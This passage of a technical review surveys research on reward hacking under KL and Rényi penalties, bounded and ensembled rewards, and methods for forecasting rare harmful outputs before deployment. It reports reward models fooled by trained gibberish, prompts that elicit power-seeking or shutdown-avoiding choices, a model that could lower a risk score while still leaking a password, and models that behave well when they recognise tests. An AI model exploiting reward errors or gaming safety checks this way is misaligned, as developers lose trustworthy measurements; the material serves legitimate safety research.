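| 10,000 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 million |

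At a = 3, the variance is finite and χ² grows with the threshold, so a chi-squared penalty rules these policies out. At a = 1.5, χ² shrinks towards zero, and the penalty fails just as a KL penalty does. At a = 2, χ² stays constant for these policies. But the variance is infinite, and another policy that spreads the increase over many high rewards can still gain without limit, though very slowly.

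The penalty is hard to estimate during training. In the middle row with a = 2, outputs above the threshold make up one in 1,000 of the new policy's outputs, and each is 100,000 times more likely than before. They account for nearly all of χ², yet about 94% of batches of 64 outputs would contain none of them.

### The best policy under each penalty

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's factor L is proportional to e^(U/β), as noted earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that, under a limit on the Rényi divergence, the factor is instead proportional to

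max(U − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the limit determines the threshold t. (The exception is a limit so loose that the policy can produce only outputs with the maximum reward.) With α = 2 and t = 0, an output with a reward of 100 gets 10 times the factor of an output with a reward of 10. With KL and β = 1, it gets about 10^39 times the factor.

The slower growth of the factor above t limits the influence of extreme rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues credit the truncation at t instead, but truncation removes outputs with low rewards.

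This protection also limits how much training can favour rare outputs that deserve their high rewards. Suppose an excellent solution has a probability of one in a million. A limit of 0.69 nats on the Rényi divergence of order 2 lets training raise that probability to about one in 1,000, while the same limit on KL would allow about 7%. A Rényi penalty may therefore be a poor choice when the goal is to find rare successes.

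### Guarantees for sub-Weibull rewards

Hölder's bound grows exponentially with the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive a bound that grows more slowly for *sub-Weibull* rewards, whose distance from their mean exceeds x with probability at most 2exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. A θ of 2 corresponds to tails like the normal distribution's, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails, but not power laws. The gain in average reward is then at most

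C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends on α and θ.

This rules out an unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence, but the constants are large. With α = 2 and θ = 0.5, c is at least 9.1, so the bound is about 335C even for a policy that has not changed. Hölder's bound is smaller until the divergence reaches about 12 nats.

The same theory covers best-of-N selection, whose Rényi divergence from the reference policy is at most

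(1/(α − 1)) · log(N^α/(α(N − 1) + 1)).

This is never more than log N, so for sub-Weibull rewards the gain in proxy reward grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). True utility may still not improve in the limit, as Kwa and colleagues prove for selection by a score threshold when errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties in their experiment with rewards raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10. At a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model for the proxy reward. They evaluated the results on 128 held-out prompts with a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that was not used in training.

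The evaluator's score, which collapsed under KL, typically rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

This supports the theory, but a stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the collapse. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, β = 1, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as α rises, so the Rényi penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for any given policy.

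The heavy tails were also artificial. If the original rewards were roughly normal, the transformed ones have finite moments of every order, so any α above 1 satisfies Hölder's condition. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a power-law reward needs a higher α. One check for heavy tails used the average of exp(−0.4r), where r is the reward. This average rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million after the transformation at a power of 8, but it is sensitive to very low rewards, whereas catastrophic Goodhart depends on very high ones.

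In a second test, Zhang, Li and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, and the evaluator's score again rose and levelled off. The noise averaged zero for every output, so the model could not raise its expected reward by exploiting it. The test used Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 but no KL penalty, so it shows that training was stable but not that Rényi penalties were better than KL.

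### Gibberish with high rewards

A third experiment used errors that already existed in a reward model. It adapted an attack from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). In the original attack, a language model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each token with another, which usually turns the response into nonsense. A reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise that score, with no KL penalty.

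The table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter reward models on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The first model had ranked top on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

| Responses | Average score, Llama-based model | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
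| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack using another model's token numbering | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack using shuffled tokens | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The reward models gave random tokens low scores, so they did not favour nonsense in general. Training found particular patterns that the models scored too highly. In the first attack on the Llama-based model, these patterns also had to be long. The average score was about 7 after 1,792 tokens and above 30 after 2,048.

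These errors are serious, but much smaller than those the KL theorem requires. The highest average in the table is about 2.5 times the average for GPT-5's answers, whereas the theorem depends on rewards that can be thousands or millions of times larger than usual.

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang, Li and colleagues used a version of this attack on the Llama-based model. With a KL penalty, a second reward model's score eventually fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two models' scores tended to rise together and then level off. The upper tail of the Llama-based model's scores was also lighter than with the KL penalty, especially at order 4.

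The second score is weak evidence of better answers. Both reward models scored the responses without seeing the prompts, so their scores could not measure whether a response answered its prompt. The evaluator in the earlier experiment is also from the same family as the two models that gave high scores to gibberish.

### When true utility must rise

A limit on the proxy reward does not guarantee that true utility V will rise, but Hölder's inequality limits how far its average can fall. If V has finite variance, that fall is at most √χ² standard deviations.

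Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a stronger result by assuming that U and V have a correlation r above zero under the reference policy. Let u and v be the two quantities rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then u = rv + √(1 − r²)·w, where w also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new policy can raise the average of w by at most √χ², so

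E_π[v] ≥ (E_π[u] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. If training raises the average proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations, true utility must rise by at least 0.375. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so true utility might not improve.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise true utility under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is

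E_π[v] ≥ r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[u]²).

In the first case above, the newer bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds are positive in the same cases, so the newer one does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by 1 + s·u, with s small enough that no probability becomes negative. The order-2 solution has this form when it truncates nothing. Under this mild reweighting, the average of v rises by exactly r·s, regardless of how the error depends on utility. In the previous section's example of an unbiased proxy whose high-scoring outputs nearly all had a V of −100, it could raise average V by about 0.04, whereas strict selection would be disastrous.

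### Penalising changes in visited states

A penalty on each action may miss a large change in the eventual outcome when an agent takes many actions. Suppose a system that controls insulin gives the lower of two doses 60% of the time instead of 50%. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision, but over 100 independent decisions the average number of low doses rises from 50 to 60, two standard deviations above the old average.

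Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. In their traffic simulation, the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and true utility depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, automated cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast while other cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so a penalty on unusual states discourages it.

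They compared the penalties in four simulated environments and in chatbot training. The table gives the median true reward from five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Watering tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
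| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

In all four simulated environments, penalising changes in states and actions worked better than penalising actions alone. Replacing KL with χ² usually made less difference. For the chatbot, which answers one prompt at a time, penalising states and actions is equivalent to penalising actions alone. χ² beat KL there by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty according to the true reward it produced, which designers could not do in practice.

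Penalising visited states requires an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each one. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method trained its estimating network too little, so some policies still spent time in states that the reference policy had never visited. More training reduced this considerably. But their bound on the estimation error shrinks only as n^(−1/4) for n samples, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. They also acknowledge that the network may miss rare events that the reference policy never encountered, and neither bound on true utility covers these cases.

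### Bounded rewards

Another remedy is to limit the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most √(d/2), which is 0.1 at d = 0.02. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The choice of bound affects the results of training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the same reward. Their own method uses σ(r − r₀), where r is the response's score, r₀ is the score of a response from the starting model, and σ is the function that turns score differences into preference probabilities. A response that scores 2 points above r₀ gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 10,000 points above it still gets no more than 1. The table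 shows how often a separate language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled using the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r₀) | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the mean, so higher scores kept raising the maximum reward. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that a fixed upper limit did reduce reward exploitation, though they were studying ordinary exploitation rather than heavy-tailed errors. Part of the benefit came from stabilising a second network that predicts future rewards, and the effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no such network.

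A bound limits how much an error can raise the reward, but it does not correct the ranking. Gibberish that scores 26 points more than a good answer would still get almost the maximum reward of 1.

Bounding rewards also causes problems when true utility is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits are heavy-tailed, so if engineers clip the agent's rewards, it has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

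Suppose rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1. One strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest, while a second earns 0.5 every day. After clipping, the first strategy averages 0.98 a day and looks better than the second, although it actually loses about 9 a day on average.

Clipping does less harm when the reward is already only a rough proxy for the intended goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

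### Combining reward models

Engineers can also score each output with several reward models, though the benefit depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose five models have independent errors that follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and a minimum of 1, so each error exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. The average of the five errors exceeds 100 with probability about 1 in 50,000, usually because one of them exceeds 500. Averaging leaves the tail exponent at 2. Taking the lowest of the five scores raises the exponent to 10, and the resulting error exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10^20, because all five errors must exceed 100 at once.

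Real reward models often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes, so these figures are far too optimistic. Fu and colleagues note earlier findings that combining models reduces over-optimisation but leaves the errors the models share. In their comparison, a reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 0.1% for the single model and 70.8% for σ(r − r₀).

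Liu, Sun and Zheng had less success with a group of reward models in chatbot training. They used a model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion to stand in for true reward. The group improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case reward was lower than that of their method. They suggest combining several reward models into a better proxy, then applying their penalty to it.

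## Estimating rare failures before deployment

Developers typically test a language model's safety on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a widely used model answers billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. By the 3/n bound, a million tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in a million, so there could still be up to about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

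### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure may be rare because few users send the input that causes it, or because the model fails only occasionally on a common input. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

The *elicitation probability* p(x) is the chance that the model produces a specified behaviour in response to input x. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs that users send. An input that makes up one in 100 million queries and always causes a failure adds one in 100 million to this rate. So does a group of inputs that makes up 1% of queries and causes a failure once in a million attempts. Testers could find failures in the common group by repeating its inputs several million times, but repetition does not help with an input missing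 from the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating the same request many times. They used 313 harmful requests from a public safety test, with nothing added to bypass the models' safety training. They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate language model judged which answers were harmful.

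| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Its mistakes could still explain some of the requests with only one or two flagged answers.

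### Forecasting the riskiest query

Elicitation probabilities also carry some information about inputs that a test has missed. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. A larger set of queries probably contains something riskier still. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory to extend the pattern:

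1. Draw m test queries from the distribution that users' queries will follow, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, a p of 1% gives −1.5 and a p of 50% gives 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the chance that a new query exceeds the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
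5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight-line fit corresponds to a special case of the generalised Pareto distribution, which other researchers use to extrapolate CVaR. When the shape parameter ξ is zero, the chance of exceeding a threshold by more than y falls as e^(−y/σ), so its logarithm is a straight line in y. The method therefore assumes that the scores have a light, exponential tail. It does not model how the harm from each failure is distributed.

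On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the example above, the factor is 2/3, which gives these forecasts.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query's p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The line also gives the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. Together with the test results, it can be used to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, which is

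1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on attempts to obtain dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which a program can calculate without sampling any answers. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries, and most of the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000.

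The alternative was to fit a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test queries. In the table, a log error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, riskiest query's p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mean log error, share of queries above a threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Mean log error, chance of at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
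| Forecasts of the riskiest query's p that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. When it is wrong, it usually underestimates the risk, which is the more dangerous error because it can persuade a developer that a model is safe to release.

The extreme-value forecasts of the riskiest query's p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the mean log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method is therefore usually informative, but it occasionally fails badly, partly because each forecast relies on only ten queries and a different test set could give a very different line.

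In a smaller experiment that came closer to what developers want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and measured how often they contained useful information. The forecasts for the riskiest query had a mean log error of only 0.17, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when its probability of producing useful information would exceed 50%.

They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to adapt a model to a particular job, and looked for prompts that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The gap was smaller (14 against 18) on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The questions were multiple-choice,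 and a model may act differently in a more realistic setting.

These deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extend the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test, which is a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by repetition is expensive, because nearly all the samples are harmless. *Importance sampling* draws answers from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If π(y|x) is the original model's probability of answer y to query x, and ρ(y|x) is the comparison model's, each harmful answer counts as

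π(y|x) / ρ(y|x),

each harmless answer counts as zero, and the estimate of p is the average over all the samples.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the comparison model with probability 0.5, so each occurrence is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 samples from the comparison model, the answer appears about 500 times, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001. Its typical error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million samples to be as precise.

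This is an ideal case, because every harmful answer has the same weight. Now suppose there are two harmful answers, each with probability 0.00005 under the original model. The comparison model gives the first answer in half of its samples, but gives the second only once in 100,000 samples on average. With 1,000 samples, there is a 99% chance that the second answer never appears, and the estimate is then about half the true value. If the second answer does appear, it has a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but it depends heavily on a rare event, which is the problem importance sampling was supposed to solve.

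The comparison model must therefore fail in the same ways as the original, only more often. Angell and colleagues alter the original model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. A large alteration produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's, so they choose the version that gives the most reliable estimates on a small share of the queries. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model.

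On the 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Other tests covered flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions. Across all the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with a larger reduction for rarer behaviours, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

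The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, because they had nothing to compare the estimate with. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is not much better as a reference, since the true probability could plausibly be from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

Estimates that needed less compute made it possible to study how much a request's wording matters. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning roughly the same and not trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence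 that the probability is low for other wordings.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. It does show how to combine the two approaches. Importance sampling estimates p for each test query, and an extreme-value method extends the results to new queries.

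*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents another framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. According to Angell and colleagues, the framework changes outputs step by step in a way that favours the behaviour of interest. They report that the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories rather than safety failures.

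### Why a forecast can be wrong

Importance sampling deliberately produces many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this could be dangerous, even during a test, if the failures are severe. They prefer to extrapolate from less serious results, so they analyse the errors in Jones and colleagues' forecast. Their method works with any *risk score* that measures how close a system comes to failing on a given task.

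Let M be the number of test tasks and N the number of deployment tasks. For large M, the forecast minus the highest score in deployment is approximately

T + C − G,

where T is noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from kinds of task that the test has missed.

The noise term T has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. It would be present even if the tail were perfectly straight, because the ten highest test scores and the highest deployment score all depend partly on luck. With ten points, it also makes forecasts too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The line therefore overstates how fast scores rise with rarity. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' results, where about two-thirds of the forecasts for the riskiest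 query were too high.

The curvature term C depends on the model. If the tail is lighter than an exponential, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks raises the top score by less than the previous one did, so a straight-line extrapolation overestimates the top score, whereas it underestimates the score if the tail is heavier. For a power law, the approximation also fails, which adds an error about as large as the noise.

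The missing-kind term G always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. A line fitted to scores on the other tasks cannot predict scores on the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that changing the forecasting method would not help if scores on common tasks contain little information about scores on the rare kind.

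They tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The risk score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found is therefore not a dependable safety margin.

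### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Risk-averse training tries to reduce the worst losses, whereas their training tries to make the worst scores easier to predict from ordinary ones. Each step works as follows:

1. Split a large set of training tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
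2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the test set and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and add up the squared errors.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a task's risk score.

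Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in two settings that they designed so that the original forecast would usually miss a dangerous kind of task. In the first, a language model with 600 million parameters had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. In the second, a simulated agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps.

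The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast based on its past errors, without changing the model.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, with correction | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
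| Training for predictable failures, with correction | about 75 | 52 |

Because these are squared errors, a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller. Without the correction, ordinary training to reduce risk improved the forecast on the grid just as much. Training for predictable failures also made the systems safer in both settings. In the password game, it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did training to reduce risk directly.

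Compression of the scores explains part of the improvement. If training pushes all the highest scores closer together, almost any line through them will be accurate, even if the tail is no straighter than before. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the password game. The main method reduced the total squared error by a factor of 185. After they rescaled the scores to undo the compression, the error was five times larger than the original model's. They treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic, because a compressed tail really is easier to forecast and there are other ways to allow for compression. But it suggests the method mostly shrank the tail instead of straightening it.

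A gentler version limits both compression and changes to individual scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game, or 3.5 after rescaling. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. These smaller gains are better evidence that training can make the shape of a tail more predictable while leaving the model largely unchanged.

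The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. Their first attempt at that size reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44, which they attribute to a small initial error and too little training. With a stronger instruction to protect the password and newly generated attacks, the error fell at least 131-fold at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The training also needs thousands of scored tasks that include the rare kinds, and the models were tested only on new tasks of kinds they had trained on. The training may therefore not help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought to include.

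Goodhart's law also applies to the risk score, since a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. The score in the password game depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 388 of them leaked the password, 170 of those only after the first token. After training, none did. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking with measures not used in training, though a check can detect only the evasions its designers think to look for.

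### Estimates from a network's internals

Extrapolation and importance sampling both rely mainly on running a model and observing what it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without having to find an input that causes one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simplified example in which a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small for any test to measure. This estimate depends on the independence assumption, because if the features are always active together, the probability is one in 100.

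ARC proposes estimating the probability for a real network by following the distribution of its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The simplest version treats the activations at each layer as normally distributed and calculates their mean and covariance layer by layer up to the output. The network never has to process a catastrophic input. ARC hopes that such methods could expose a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Such a model would occasionally make a mistake, and an estimate could include mistakes too rare for testers to observe.

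The proposal also needs a reliable catastrophe detector, which ARC acknowledges nobody knows how to build. As of 2024, ARC's methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton then compared several methods on a simpler task. Given random inputs to a small language model, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true frequencies. Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, used the model's activations:

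1. Run n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each set of activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every such part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial cases.
4. Count how often the target token wins.

With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million cases, but they are realistic only if the two parts are independent. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that importance sampling did better than the methods based on activations, and that both did better than ordinary sampling.

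*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this ranking of methods depends on how the estimates are scored. The importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton used a measure of error that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. A developer could not make this adjustment without already knowing the probability they are trying to estimate.

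Parulekar and Liu compared the unadjusted estimates on the same three small models, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided estimates of zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a method that splits a very rare event into several less rare ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with many artificial sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It copies these and varies the copies slightly, keeping each at least as close to the target as the current threshold requires. It then tightens the threshold and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold.

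The new method's estimates were less biased than those from quadratic logit decomposition, but varied more between tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method relies on an approximate distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where the tail of that distribution was wrong.

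ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove more. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study basic networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method tracks the mean and covariance of each layer's activations, and higher-order quantities that describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. They prove that, for a network of width n and fixed depth, the method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time if the required accuracy is high enough and the activation functions are polynomial.

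The new method's advantage over ordinary sampling was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000.

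These results do not yet apply to trained models. In networks with eight hidden layers and width 256, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method also assumes that activations stay close to a normal distribution, but training can create the kind of unusual structure that matters for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator extra information about this structure and updating it at each training step, but nobody has shown how. The center has also announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks.

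If the method can be extended, engineers could train a model directly to reduce its estimated frequency of catastrophes. The estimate could include dangerous events that never occur in ordinary training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to train a model until this estimate is acceptably small. However, training could also lower the estimate by exploiting its errors rather than by making catastrophes rarer.

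### When the inputs change

Every estimated failure rate applies to a particular source of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries are drawn independently from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a given query, so they would need a representative set of queries to estimate the risk of a whole deployment. Wu and colleagues need a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for what people type into a chatbot.

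A small change in the distribution of inputs can make an estimate of rare failures useless. Suppose one prompt in a billion contains an attack that always works, and after someone publishes the attack, one prompt in 1,000 does. Failures become a million times more common, although the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of prompts is only about 0.013 nats. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that, however small the KL divergence between test and deployment inputs, the highest risk scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

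In another password game experiment, the test prompts came from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, so a model can learn to fail predictably under a change that its developers can reproduce. This training still required examples of the stronger attacks.

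Attackers make rare failures harder to estimate because they choose their inputs. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker can try 25 wordings, keep the one that comes closest to working, and repeat it thousands of times. If that wording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, whatever the average risk of the original 25.

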